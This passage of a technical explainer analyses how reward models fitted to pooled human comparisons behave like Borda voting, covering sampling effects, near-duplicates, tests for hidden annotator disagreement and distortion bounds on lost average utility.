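Σ_y μ(y)·σ(r(x) − r(y)) = B(x).

The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for x. The function f(t) = Σ_y μ(y)·σ(t − r(y)) is the same for every response and increases with t. Since f(r(x)) = B(x), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

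The proof uses only the win rates, so it doesn't depend on why people choose as they do. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo's work already contained the equation for the average win rate, although he assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the ranking result in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF. Procaccia and colleagues show that, with equal sampling, the ranking stays the same if developers penalize large rewards, as they often do to keep the scores finite.

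The gap between the Borda ranking and the ranking by average utility depends on β. At low β the logistic curve is nearly straight, so the two rankings mostly agree. At high β, each person contributes the share of responses that they like less than x, which is x's percentile in their own ranking. A percentile of 95 means that the person likes x better than 95% of the alternatives, but it doesn't show by how much. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, their percentiles rise along an S-shaped curve, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda scores therefore tend to underweight very high and very low utilities.

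Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with options numbered from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 is worth its number to everyone. An option at 0.8 or above is worth twice its number to half the people and nothing to the rest. Every option's average utility therefore equals its number, so option 1 is the best. But if people make no errors, the Borda score rises to 0.9 just below option 0.8 and drops to 0.45 at option 0.8. Option 1 scores only 0.55, the same as option 0.45. The reward fitted to simulated choices closely followed the Borda scores, not the average utilities.

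Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied real preference data in which the disagreement came from the instructions. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters were told to choose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers tested fitted rewards on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. A reward fitted to the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher in 52% of the pairs, one fitted to the harmlessness data in 4%, and one fitted to both in 25%. The combined reward predicted which answers to ordinary prompts people found helpful almost as well as the helpfulness reward did (68% against 73%), so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed much of a problem.

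The Borda rule also has advantages. Halpern and colleagues say it favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority supports but others strongly dislike. Critics reply that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

### The choice of comparisons can change the winner

The Borda score depends on μ as well as on people's preferences. Suppose 50% of people rank three responses in the order a, b, c, 35% in the order b, c, a, 10% in the order c, a, b and 5% in the order b, a, c. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume they always choose the response they rank higher.

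| Response | Win rate against a | Against b | Against c | Borda score, equal sampling | Borda score, weights 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 60% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.575 |
| b | 40% | 50% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| c | 45% | 10% | 50% | 0.35 | 0.21 |

With equal sampling, b wins because it beats c by a wide margin. If c makes up only 10% of the sampled responses, that margin counts for less and a wins. The winner depends only on c's share of the sample, changing from a to b when that share exceeds two ninths. The annotators' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons from the same μ would not remove this dependence. The rankings also do not determine whether a or b has the higher average utility.

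The equal-sampling fit also gets the direct comparison between a and b wrong. Its rewards are about 0.86 for a, 1.08 for b and 0 for c, which implies that b beats a 55% of the time, but a actually beats b 60% of the time. The error arises because the fit matches the average win rates.

Annotators could also exploit the dependence on c. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that people can have an incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda rule. If a third of the people who rank a first, b second and c third claimed to prefer c to b, the score of b under equal sampling would fall from 0.60 to 0.54, and a would win.

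Developers determine μ by choosing which models generate the responses and with what settings. If the reference policy generates them all, the reward measures how often people prefer a response to that policy's usual answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the point to public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which fit a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes of users with different preferences and tasks. A model's rank on such a leaderboard can depend on which other models it is compared with.

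The theorem also assumes that developers draw the two responses in a pair independently. If they always pair one model's answers with another's, the two models' answers are compared against different sets of responses. The function f in the proof then differs between responses, and the fitted reward need not follow average win rates.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often give the same answer in several wordings, and this can change μ by accident. Procaccia and colleagues call such responses approximate clones and construct a population in which copying one response changes the winner. With utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its β is about 4.6, and it consists of three groups:

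- For 40% of people, a is worth 1, b is worth 0.5 and c is worth 0.
- For 30%, c is worth 1, a is worth 0.5 and b is worth 0.
- For 30%, b is worth 1, c is worth 0.5 and a is worth 0.

| Response | Average utility | Borda score | Borda score after copying c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.55 | 0.530 | 0.510 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.535 |
| c | 0.45 | 0.470 | 0.478 |

The original fit ranks the responses by average utility. The population prefers b to c 64% of the time but a to c only 45% of the time, so adding a second copy of c gives response b another favourable comparison and response a another unfavourable one. This moves b into first place, although the copy adds no information about anyone's preferences.

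Developers can merge exact copies of a response before training, but paraphrases are harder to handle. Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a feature space and weight it by the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If the space is a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy share the rest. With this weighting, the fit ranks responses by a weighted average win rate, and adding a sufficiently close copy changes the rewards very little.

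Procaccia and colleagues compared the standard and weighted fits on the prompt "Describe Paris", before and after adding near-copies to the data. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward before the near-copies were added and descriptions of art the highest afterward. The weighted fit gave about the same rewards both times. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the problem, and they say it does not show how common the problem is in practice.

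The guarantee assumes that people have similar utilities for responses with similar features. This assumption may fail when two answers differ by a single "not". Halpern and colleagues point out that developers must now decide which responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates. The proof also assumes many comparisons of each pair, but a newly generated response often appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses first. Even perfect weights would correct only μ, because the choices would still follow an S-shaped curve. When the responses are evenly spread out, the weighted fit is identical to the standard one.

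### Majority-vote labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects ask several people about each pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice, treating the split in the votes as noise. With enough annotators per pair, this turns every win rate above 50% into 100% and every win rate below 50% into 0%. Under equal sampling, a response's Borda score then depends only on how many others it beats by a majority. The Copeland rule ranks responses by that number.

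In the earlier three-response example, a has a win rate of 60% against b and 55% against c, so with majority labels a wins under any μ that includes all three responses. The same holds whenever one response beats each of the others by a majority. Because some responses never lose under majority labels, their fitted rewards would grow without limit, so the fit needs a penalty on large rewards. The effect is only partial with few annotators, since a majority vote among three people drawn at random raises a 60% win rate only to 65%.

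Majority labels discard information that is useful for estimating average utility. In pooled comparisons, only the size of the win rate reflects how strong people's preferences are, and majority labels remove it. In the 18% example, they would give a clear win to a at β = 1 and to b at β = 10, although a's true win rates are 52% and 40%. Majority labels make the reward less sensitive to the choice of comparisons, but also to how much people care.

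### Simple reward models and unanimous preferences

A fit that can give every response its own score always respects unanimous preferences. If everyone prefers x to y, everyone is more likely to choose x over any third response than to choose y over it, so x has the higher Borda score. Real reward models compute all their scores from a shared set of parameters, and Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that such models can violate unanimous preferences.

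They study linear rewards. A language model represents each response as a list of features, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, and developers fit only the weights. A version of their construction uses two features and places response a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Two thirds of people value the sum of the features, so they rank a first and c last. The other third want as little of the first feature as possible, so they have the opposite ranking. If nobody makes errors, people split two to one on every pair. The best fit spaces the three rewards evenly, which requires a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second.

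We now add near-copies of a and b, each with 0.01 less of the first feature, and a near-copy of c at (−0.01, 0.02). Everyone prefers this copy to c, because its features have a higher sum and it has less of the first feature. The new comparisons hardly change the fitted weights, which become about 0.46 and 0.02. The copy's reward is therefore about 0.004 lower than that of c, even though everyone prefers the copy.

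The two versions of c have such similar features that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that disagreement discourages large reward gaps, which effectively limits the size of the weights. Within that limit, common comparisons and pairs with very different features mainly determine the weights, so the fitted reward can rank two similar responses against a unanimous preference.

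More complex reward models can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for small neural networks of any fixed width of at least two if their parameters are bounded. Ge and colleagues show that every linear method that uses only the majority's choices also violates unanimity for some population. Changing the data is more promising. Under suitable assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy recover unanimity for linear rewards when the feature differences between compared responses are equally long and point evenly in all directions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead presents a fitting algorithm that violates unanimity less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

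These proofs show that failures exist but not how often a large reward model would misrank a pair on which all raters agree. Developers often train the features along with the weights, which gives the model more freedom than the linear theory allows. Large groups of raters also rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, since one response can easily be better than another on all of them.

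## How to tell whether a dataset hides disagreement

A reward fitted to pooled choices does not show whether the people who made them disagreed, but developers can check for this separately. The easiest check uses only win rates. Others need several people to judge the same pair, or one person to judge it twice, and the most demanding involve training a different kind of reward model.

### The odds-product test

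In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds in favour of x over y are s(x)/s(y). If we multiply the odds around a loop of three responses, every strength cancels:

s(a)/s(b) × s(b)/s(c) × s(c)/s(a) = 1.

The product must therefore equal 1 if any single set of rewards explains the win rates. In the earlier example where the winner depended on how often c was sampled, a beats b 60% of the time, b beats c 90% and c beats a 45%. The odds are 1.5, 9 and 0.82, and their product is about 11. The first two win rates imply that a should beat c 93% of the time, but it does so only 55% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, the logarithm of the product has a standard error of about 0.44. The logarithm of 11 is 2.4, so the result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

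Passing the test does not rule out hidden disagreement. A dataset with only two responses always passes, because two responses form no loop and some reward gap matches any win rate between 0 and 1. Larger sets can also pass. Suppose half of a population assigns each response some utility u and the other half assigns it 1 − u. Every win rate is then 50% and every product is 1, although the two halves have opposite preferences.

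When people are split unequally, the product can differ from 1 by too little to notice. For example, if 70% of people have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for three responses, the other 30% have the reverse, and β is 5, the product is about 1.8. An analyst would need roughly 320 comparisons of each pair for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

A failure does not prove disagreement either. For example, a single rater whose choices follow a straight line instead of the logistic curve could have win rates of 65%, 65% and 80%, which give a product of 0.86. Language-model datasets also often contain only one comparison of each pair, so developers would have to collect repeated comparisons for selected triples to run the test.

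### When a single reward can fit the data

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the general condition behind this test. They start from the records themselves, each of which contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. For a given prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of records in which y is the chosen response and y′ the rejected one. The win rate of y over y′ is P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y)), and these win rates are all the preference information that the records contain. A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce them exactly if and only if some positive function h satisfies

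P(y, y′) / P(y′, y) = h(y) / h(y′)

for every pair that the data compare. Here h plays the role of the strength s, and multiplying the condition around a loop gives the odds-product test. The reverse also holds if the data compare every pair. If every triple passes, we can pick any response z, set h(z) to 1 and h(y) to the odds of y against z, and the condition follows.

The way developers generate pairs can enforce this condition. Suppose they draw the chosen response from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected response independently from another, p₋. Then P(y, y′) = p₊(y)·p₋(y′), and the condition holds with h = p₊/p₋. For example, a developer might label a strong model's answers as chosen and a weak model's as rejected. If the strong model produces answers a and b with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, and the weak model produces them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, then a has strength 3 and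 b has strength 1, so a beats b 75% of the time. The data will pass the odds-product test whatever people think of the answers.

Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit when someone produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then far from independent. They suggest standard tests of conditional independence for simple settings but expect these to be difficult on high-dimensional preference data.

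When the condition fails, the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose win rates are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears. Pukdee and colleagues simulated this with 16 items, using one set of win rates that satisfied the condition and one that did not. After 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points when the condition held and 6.6 when it failed. The rewards approached the same target in both cases, so a reward that stabilizes as data accumulate may still come from a model that doesn't fit.

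### Agreement within and between annotators

If disagreement is only noise, people should contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another. Let p_i be the probability that person i chooses x over y, and let P be its average over the population. If answers are independent once we know who gave them, then

- two different people agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², and
- one person gives the same answer twice with a probability equal to the average of p_i² + (1 − p_i)².

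The second probability exceeds the first by twice the variance of p_i across people. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and calls this component persistent disagreement. The table applies the formula to three populations that each choose X over Y 60% of the time.

| Population | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier answer |
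|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same taste and makes random errors | 52% | 52% |
| The earlier 70% majority and 30% minority, β = 5 | 52% | 82% |
| A 60–40 split in which nobody makes errors | 52% | 100% |

Nobody could tell these populations apart without repeated answers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices determine only the win rate. If two populations have the same win rate, any test that uses such choices to distinguish them must therefore be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

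Forced choices also hide indifference. A "no preference" option would reveal it, but would not separate lasting disagreement from mistakes. Saravanan and colleagues show that identifying indifference and lasting disagreement requires both offering that option and repeating questions.

The two agreement rates can differ even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose all raters prefer X, but half are careful and choose it 95% of the time, while the other half guess. Self-agreement is then 10 percentage points higher than agreement between raters. Raters who remember their earlier answers also widen the gap.

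Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both annotators would pass a consistency check, but clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

### Evidence from datasets with several annotators

The two agreement rates are comparable only if they come from the same pairs, and few public datasets allow this. PRISM contains feedback from about 1,500 people in 75 countries, but each conversation has only one participant. Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?* that no two people rated the same item, so agreement between them is undefined. Participants in a similar dataset, Community Alignment, also usually chose their own topics. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) reports that they received a ready-made opening prompt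 only about 2% of the time. About 115 people labelled HH-RLHF, but *MixDPO* (2026) reports that the public release does not identify who labelled each comparison.

PRISM allows a limited check of whether people's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. These are ratings of single answers, so the 20% figure does not directly measure how often people would reverse a choice between two answers.

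MultiPref is more useful for measuring agreement between people. It contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. Jha found that the two experts disagreed on half of the pairs. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous. The two groups still ranked the six models in the dataset identically, so matching rankings do not show that annotators agree on individual pairs.

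In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three to five people scored each of HelpSteer2's 12,000 pairs. The researchers counted a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were contested.

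Slips alone could produce figures this large. Four raters who share one taste and each choose the better response 90% of the time would split on 34% of pairs. At 80% accuracy, they would split on 59%. Also at 80% accuracy, when two raters agree with each other and another two agree with each other, the two groups would contradict each other about 11% of the time, which is more than the 9.2% in Jha's comparison. The figures therefore do not show that experts and crowdworkers have different tastes.

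Zhang and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement in contested pairs is sincere. In one case, annotators disagreed about whether a 356-word or a 53-word reply better answered a question about gold and silver necklaces. The researchers read samples of contested pairs and assigned each one or more causes. Differences in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that factors such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence that the annotators had something real to disagree about. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and without repeated judgments they couldn't measure how many annotators would have changed their minds if asked again.

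They also tested whether reward models distinguish contested pairs from those on which annotators agree. A Bradley–Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 79% on agreed pairs and 80% on contested ones. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 66%, but still did not separate the two kinds of pair. A perfect fit to the individual labels would give an evenly split pair a reward gap of zero, but a reward model has to predict how people will divide on a new pair from its text alone, and neither training method produced a model that did so.

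### Modelling the spread of rewards

Standard reward models have no separate output for disagreement. In distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train a model to output a probability distribution over utilities for each response. It takes two forms:

- The mean-and-variance form outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for a normal distribution. The predicted chance that a beats b is Φ((m_a − m_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.
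- The categorical form assigns probabilities to a fixed set of evenly spaced utilities. The predicted chance that a beats b is the chance that a random draw for a exceeds one for b, with ties counting half.

In both forms, training maximises the probability of the recorded choices. To calculate r², the researchers divide the variance of the mean utilities across responses by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response's distribution. A low r² means that much of the variation comes from information missing from the model's input. They tested this on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness instructions.

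| Training data | r², mean-and-variance form | r², categorical form |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of comparison lowered r² in both forms. But r² was 0.53 for the mixed data in one form and for the harmlessness data alone in the other, so there is no universal threshold. A developer with no other dataset for comparison would not know whether 0.53 was low.

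The spread can also be used to make a reward more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean, which penalises answers that are good by one standard and terrible by another. With the categorical form, this change cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher from 32% to 13%, about half the standard reward's rate. Accuracy on the helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66%, slightly below the standard reward's.

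Distributional preference learning is still trained only on pooled choices, so it cannot distinguish populations with the same win rates either. It also attributes raters' random errors to hidden context. If the standard deviation is the same for every response, the mean-and-variance form is Thurstone's model of noisy judgement.

The method also draws the utilities of the two responses independently, even though the same person judges both. In the earlier example, where 18% of people strongly prefer a and the rest slightly prefer b, a wins 18% of comparisons if nobody makes errors. Drawing independently from the correct distributions would give 25%, so fitting the data would move the model away from those distributions.

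Zhang and colleagues tested how well such models identify contested pairs. They used AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random pair on which people agree, so guessing scores 0.5. Treating small reward gaps from standard Bradley–Terry models as a sign of disagreement scored between 0.44 and 0.49. The original mean-and-variance method scored 0.55 on MultiPref and 0.57 on HelpSteer2, but it predicted preferences on MultiPref with only 53% accuracy, compared with about 65% for the standard models.

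The researchers then let the two utilities be correlated during training and used the annotators' labels for ties, slight preferences and significant preferences. This raised the scores to 0.62 and 0.58 and restored the lost accuracy. A model that predicted the distribution of HelpSteer2's five-point ratings reached 0.65. Scores like these could help developers choose pairs to inspect, but they are too low to measure how much a population disagrees.

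*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a newer categorical model whose distributions can have two peaks, one for each side of a dispute. The model also treats the scores of the two responses as independent. The paper's main benchmarks measure how accurately the model predicts the preferred response, so they don't test whether the peaks correspond to real groups of people.

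### Fitting a reward for each person

If a dataset records who made each choice, developers can test whether knowing the person improves predictions. *PEBS* (2026) describes a method that calibrates a reward model's predictions separately for each rater. The method reduced prediction error for 72% of 1,394 PRISM users and increased it for the other 28%. Some of the gain may come from differences in how people use a 0–100 scale rather than in which answers they prefer.

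*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on choices. The researchers fitted one shared reward plus a personal adjustment for each user, then removed the adjustments and measured accuracy on new comparisons. In Community Alignment, where the typical user had supplied 225 pairs, removing them changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The personal adjustments had no reliable benefit in PRISM either.

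The method can detect strong disagreement. In synthetic data where users often had opposite preferences, a user's own reward predicted 91% of choices, while a single shared reward predicted 52%. When the researchers planted two opposed groups in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

Eldagla and colleagues found that a formatting error accounted for much of the reported accuracy of LoRe, an earlier method that had appeared to predict individual preferences much better. The software stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so brackets and quotation marks revealed which response had been rejected. Correcting the error reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

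Their negative result is evidence against large, stable differences that a simple adjustment to one reward model's features can capture. It doesn't rule out weaker differences or preferences that vary by topic. Even in the synthetic data, the method gave about half of the users a reward closer to someone else's true preferences than to their own.

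## How much average utility can be lost

With unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model and no KL penalty, the trained policy always gives the Borda winner. Another response may have a higher average utility. If people never make errors, the ratio of that response's average utility to the Borda winner's has no upper limit. For any finite β, the ratio has an upper limit that depends only on β.

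### Losses when people make no errors

Researchers first studied distortion in elections where voters rank the options without error. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein. If utilities can be any size, one voter with an enormous utility can outweigh everyone else, and the rankings would not reveal it. Researchers therefore usually assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, or that they run from 0 to 1.

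The Borda rule can lose almost all of the achievable average utility even under these assumptions. Suppose there are four responses, a, b, c and d, and each third of the population has a different favourite among a, b and c. Everyone values their favourite at 1, d at 0.001 and the other two responses at 0. If nobody makes errors, d beats each other response in two thirds of comparisons, because everyone ranks it second, so it wins under the Borda rule. Its average utility is 0.001, and that of a, b or c is 0.333. Lowering d's utility towards 0 makes the ratio between these averages as large as we like.

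Other rules do better, but their losses still grow with the number of responses, m. Ge and colleagues report that the best deterministic rule has distortion on the order of m² when utilities add up to 1. Gölz and colleagues note that the plurality rule, which picks the response with the most first places, achieves that distortion, although few voting theorists recommend it. Borda has infinite distortion, and so does every rule that always picks a response that beats all the others by a majority.

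Choosing at random reduces the loss to the order of √m but cannot remove it. Suppose there are 100 responses and ten equal groups of people, each with a different favourite. Any rule must give at least one of the ten favourites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose the group behind that response values it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 responses at 0.01. The group's favourite then has an average utility of 0.109, and every other response has 0.009. The rule's average utility is therefore at most 0.019, and the best response's is at least 5.7 times as high. The rule cannot correct for this because the rankings do not show which group has the strong preference.

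A language model can give an enormous number of responses to a prompt, so a bound that grows with the number of possible responses, m, guarantees developers almost nothing.

### What people's errors reveal

When people sometimes choose the response they like less, how often they do so reveals how strongly they prefer the other. In the example with four responses, most people barely prefer d to the two responses they consider worthless. At β = 4.6, they choose d over either of these only 50.1% of the time, but they choose their favourite over d 99% of the time. As a result, d's win rate against each of the others falls from 67% to 34%, and d drops from first place to last.

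Gölz and colleagues trace this idea to a 2011 paper by Ioannis Caragiannis and Procaccia. In that paper, each person votes for one response, choosing each with probability equal to its utility for them. The expected number of votes for a response then equals its total utility, so the best response wins if enough people vote. As with the linear link function discussed earlier, this works because the probabilities are linear in utility. Bradley–Terry probabilities are not linear, but they always lie between two straight lines, which is enough to limit the loss of average utility.

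### Bounding the logistic curve with straight lines

Let d = u(x) − u(y) be one person's utility gap, which lies between −1 and 1. For positive gaps, the logistic curve bends downwards. It therefore lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope T = β/4, and above the straight line that joins its values at d = 0 and d = 1, which has slope C = σ(β) − 1/2:

C·d ≤ σ(β·d) − 1/2 ≤ T·d.

For negative gaps the curve is the mirror image, so T and C change places. Because T is at least C and utilities are never negative, one inequality covers both cases:

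σ(β·d) − 1/2 ≤ T·u(x) − C·u(y).

If d is positive, the left side is at most T·u(x) − T·u(y), and replacing the second T with C can only raise the bound. If d is negative, the left side is at most C·u(x) − C·u(y), and replacing the first C with T can only raise the bound.

The right side is linear in the utilities, so we can average over the population. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and p(x, y) for its win rate against y. Applying the same argument with x and y exchanged gives a lower bound as well:

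C·U(x) − T·U(y) ≤ p(x, y) − 1/2 ≤ T·U(x) − C·U(y).

Gölz and colleagues call this the linearisation lemma. In the earlier population with a 70% majority and a 30% minority, X had an average utility of 0.245 and Y had 0.30. With β at 5, T is 1.25 and C is 0.493, so the lemma limits X's win rate to between 25% and 66%, and the actual rate was 60%.

Win rates also limit average utilities. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the upper bound cannot be negative, and therefore

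U(y) ≤ K·U(x), where K = T/C = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

K is the ratio of slopes that measures how far the logistic curve departs from a straight line. At β = 5, K is 2.53, so a response that at least ties with another has at least 39% of the other's average utility.

### The loss that no rule can avoid

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below K for large numbers of responses. Their proof uses a population that splits evenly on every pair.

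Let one of the m responses be a, and let the rest be interchangeable. A minority with share q values a at 1 and the others at 0. The majority values a at 0 and each of the others at a small utility ε. Choose q so that the two groups' effects on the win rate cancel:

q·(σ(β) − 1/2) = (1 − q)·(σ(β·ε) − 1/2).

The average utility of a is q, and that of every other response is (1 − q)·ε. Rearranging the condition gives their ratio:

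q / ((1 − q)·ε) = (σ(β·ε) − 1/2) / (ε·C).

As ε shrinks, (σ(β·ε) − 1/2)/ε approaches T, the slope of the curve at zero, so the ratio approaches T/C, which is K. With β = 4.6 and ε = 0.1, the minority makes up 18.7% of the population, slightly more than the 18% in the earlier example. Response a then has an average utility of 0.187 and the other responses have 0.081, a ratio of 2.31.

In this population, each response wins every comparison with probability 1/2. The data would look the same if any other response took the place of a, so they can't be used to identify the special response. Any rule chooses at least one response with probability at most 1/m. If that response is the special one, the rule achieves an average utility of at most q/m + (1 − q)·ε. In the numerical example with 100 responses, the best average utility is at least 2.25 times what the rule achieves. This ratio approaches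 K as the number of responses grows and ε shrinks.

### Two or more comparisons per person

A rule that uses two comparisons from each person could identify a, although every win rate is 50%. Suppose that each person in the example compares a with two of the other responses, and that their errors are independent. About 31% choose a both times, because the minority almost always does. If each person instead compares an ordinary response with a and with another ordinary response, only 25% choose the first ordinary response both times.

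Gölz and colleagues show that many familiar rules still cannot do better than K. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses to every other response by a majority, and their result covers any rule that chooses such a response with probability at most 1/m. The proof slightly raises the majority's utility for the ordinary responses. Response a then narrowly loses to all of them, so the rule can choose it with probability at most 1/m, whatever else the data contain. The same bound holds for any rule that gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to any response that beats all the others. For these rules, the proof slightly raises the majority's utility for just one ordinary response.

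The Borda rule never picks a Condorcet loser, a response that loses every pairwise majority vote, so asking each person for more comparisons does not lower the rule's worst case below K. In this population the Condorcet loser is the right choice, because its average utility is more than twice that of the others, although Gölz and colleagues call a rule that would pick a Condorcet loser arguably unnatural. Aiyer and Shao show that the ranking by average utility can be recovered if each person is asked the same question enough times.

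### Bounds for the Borda rule

The Borda winner can lose a head-to-head comparison with the best response, so the inequality for tied responses does not apply to it directly. Gölz and colleagues instead apply the lemma twice. Let w be the Borda winner, x* the response with the highest average utility, and U(μ) the average utility of a response drawn from the comparison distribution μ.

First compare w with a typical response. In every pair, the two win rates add up to 1, so the average Borda score is exactly 1/2 and the winner's score is at least that. Averaging the lemma's upper bound over opponents gives

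0 ≤ B(w) − 1/2 ≤ T·U(w) − C·U(μ),

so U(μ) is at most K·U(w). Next compare the scores of w and x*. The lemma's lower bound gives B(x*) − 1/2 ≥ C·U(x*) − T·U(μ). Since B(w) is at least B(x*),

C·U(x*) ≤ T·U(w) + (T − C)·U(μ) ≤ T·U(w) + (T − C)·K·U(w).

C·K equals T, so the right side simplifies to T·K·U(w). Dividing by C gives

U(x*) ≤ K²·U(w).

This holds for any number of responses and any μ, as long as developers draw the two responses in each pair independently. With a finite number of raters, the guarantee weakens by a term that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of that number. The term is larger if some responses rarely appear in comparisons.

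Gölz and colleagues also construct populations in which the Borda rule does worse than K. The following one has β = 10.

| Share of people | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| 4.3% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 91.0% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Average utility | 0.076 | 0.048 | 0.0095 |

The population splits evenly between a and b, and also between b and c. Raising the largest group's utility for c by a tiny amount makes c narrowly beat b. If b makes up almost all of the sampled responses, the Borda scores of a and c depend almost entirely on their win rates against b, so c wins. This happens even though a would beat c in 52% of direct comparisons, because those comparisons are too rare to change the result.

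The average utility of a is 8.0 times that of c, because b has 5.0 times the average utility of c and a has 1.6 times that of b. Yet both of these comparisons split evenly. As β grows, the best choice of utilities brings the two factors close to β/2 and 2, so the lower bound approaches β. The table compares this bound with the others.

| β | Loss that no rule can avoid (K) | Borda's distortion is at least | Borda's distortion is at most (K²) |
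|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 2.35 | 3.15 | 5.51 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

At β = 1 the bounds nearly coincide, and a developer who follows the fitted reward gets at least 85% of the best average utility. At β = 10 the guarantee falls to 4%, and in some populations the developer gets about 12%. Gölz and colleagues do not determine where Borda's distortion lies between these bounds. If people choose the worst response over the best 1% of the time, the rule-independent figure for distortion is about 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. Borda does not achieve that figure, though another aggregation rule does.

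The bounds also apply to leaderboards based on a single Bradley–Terry fit. At β = 10, the top-ranked model could have about an eighth of the average utility of a lower-ranked one. Even the upper limit of K² may not hold for Chatbot Arena, because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often and so does not draw the two models in a pair independently.

### Worst cases and observed win rates

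The populations that produce these ratios are extreme. The rule-independent proof brings the ratio close to K by using a population in which every response is nearly worthless to most people. At β = 4.6 and ε = 0.01, the minority shrinks to 2.3% of the population, and the average utilities are 0.023 and 0.010. Choosing the worse response lowers average utility by a factor of 2.35, but by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

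The absolute loss is largest in less extreme populations. If the population splits evenly between two responses at β = 4.6, their average utilities can differ by up to 0.20. The difference reaches this maximum when about 41% of people value one response at 1 and the other at 0, and the remaining 59% prefer the second response by about 0.36. The ratio of the average utilities is then only about 1.9.

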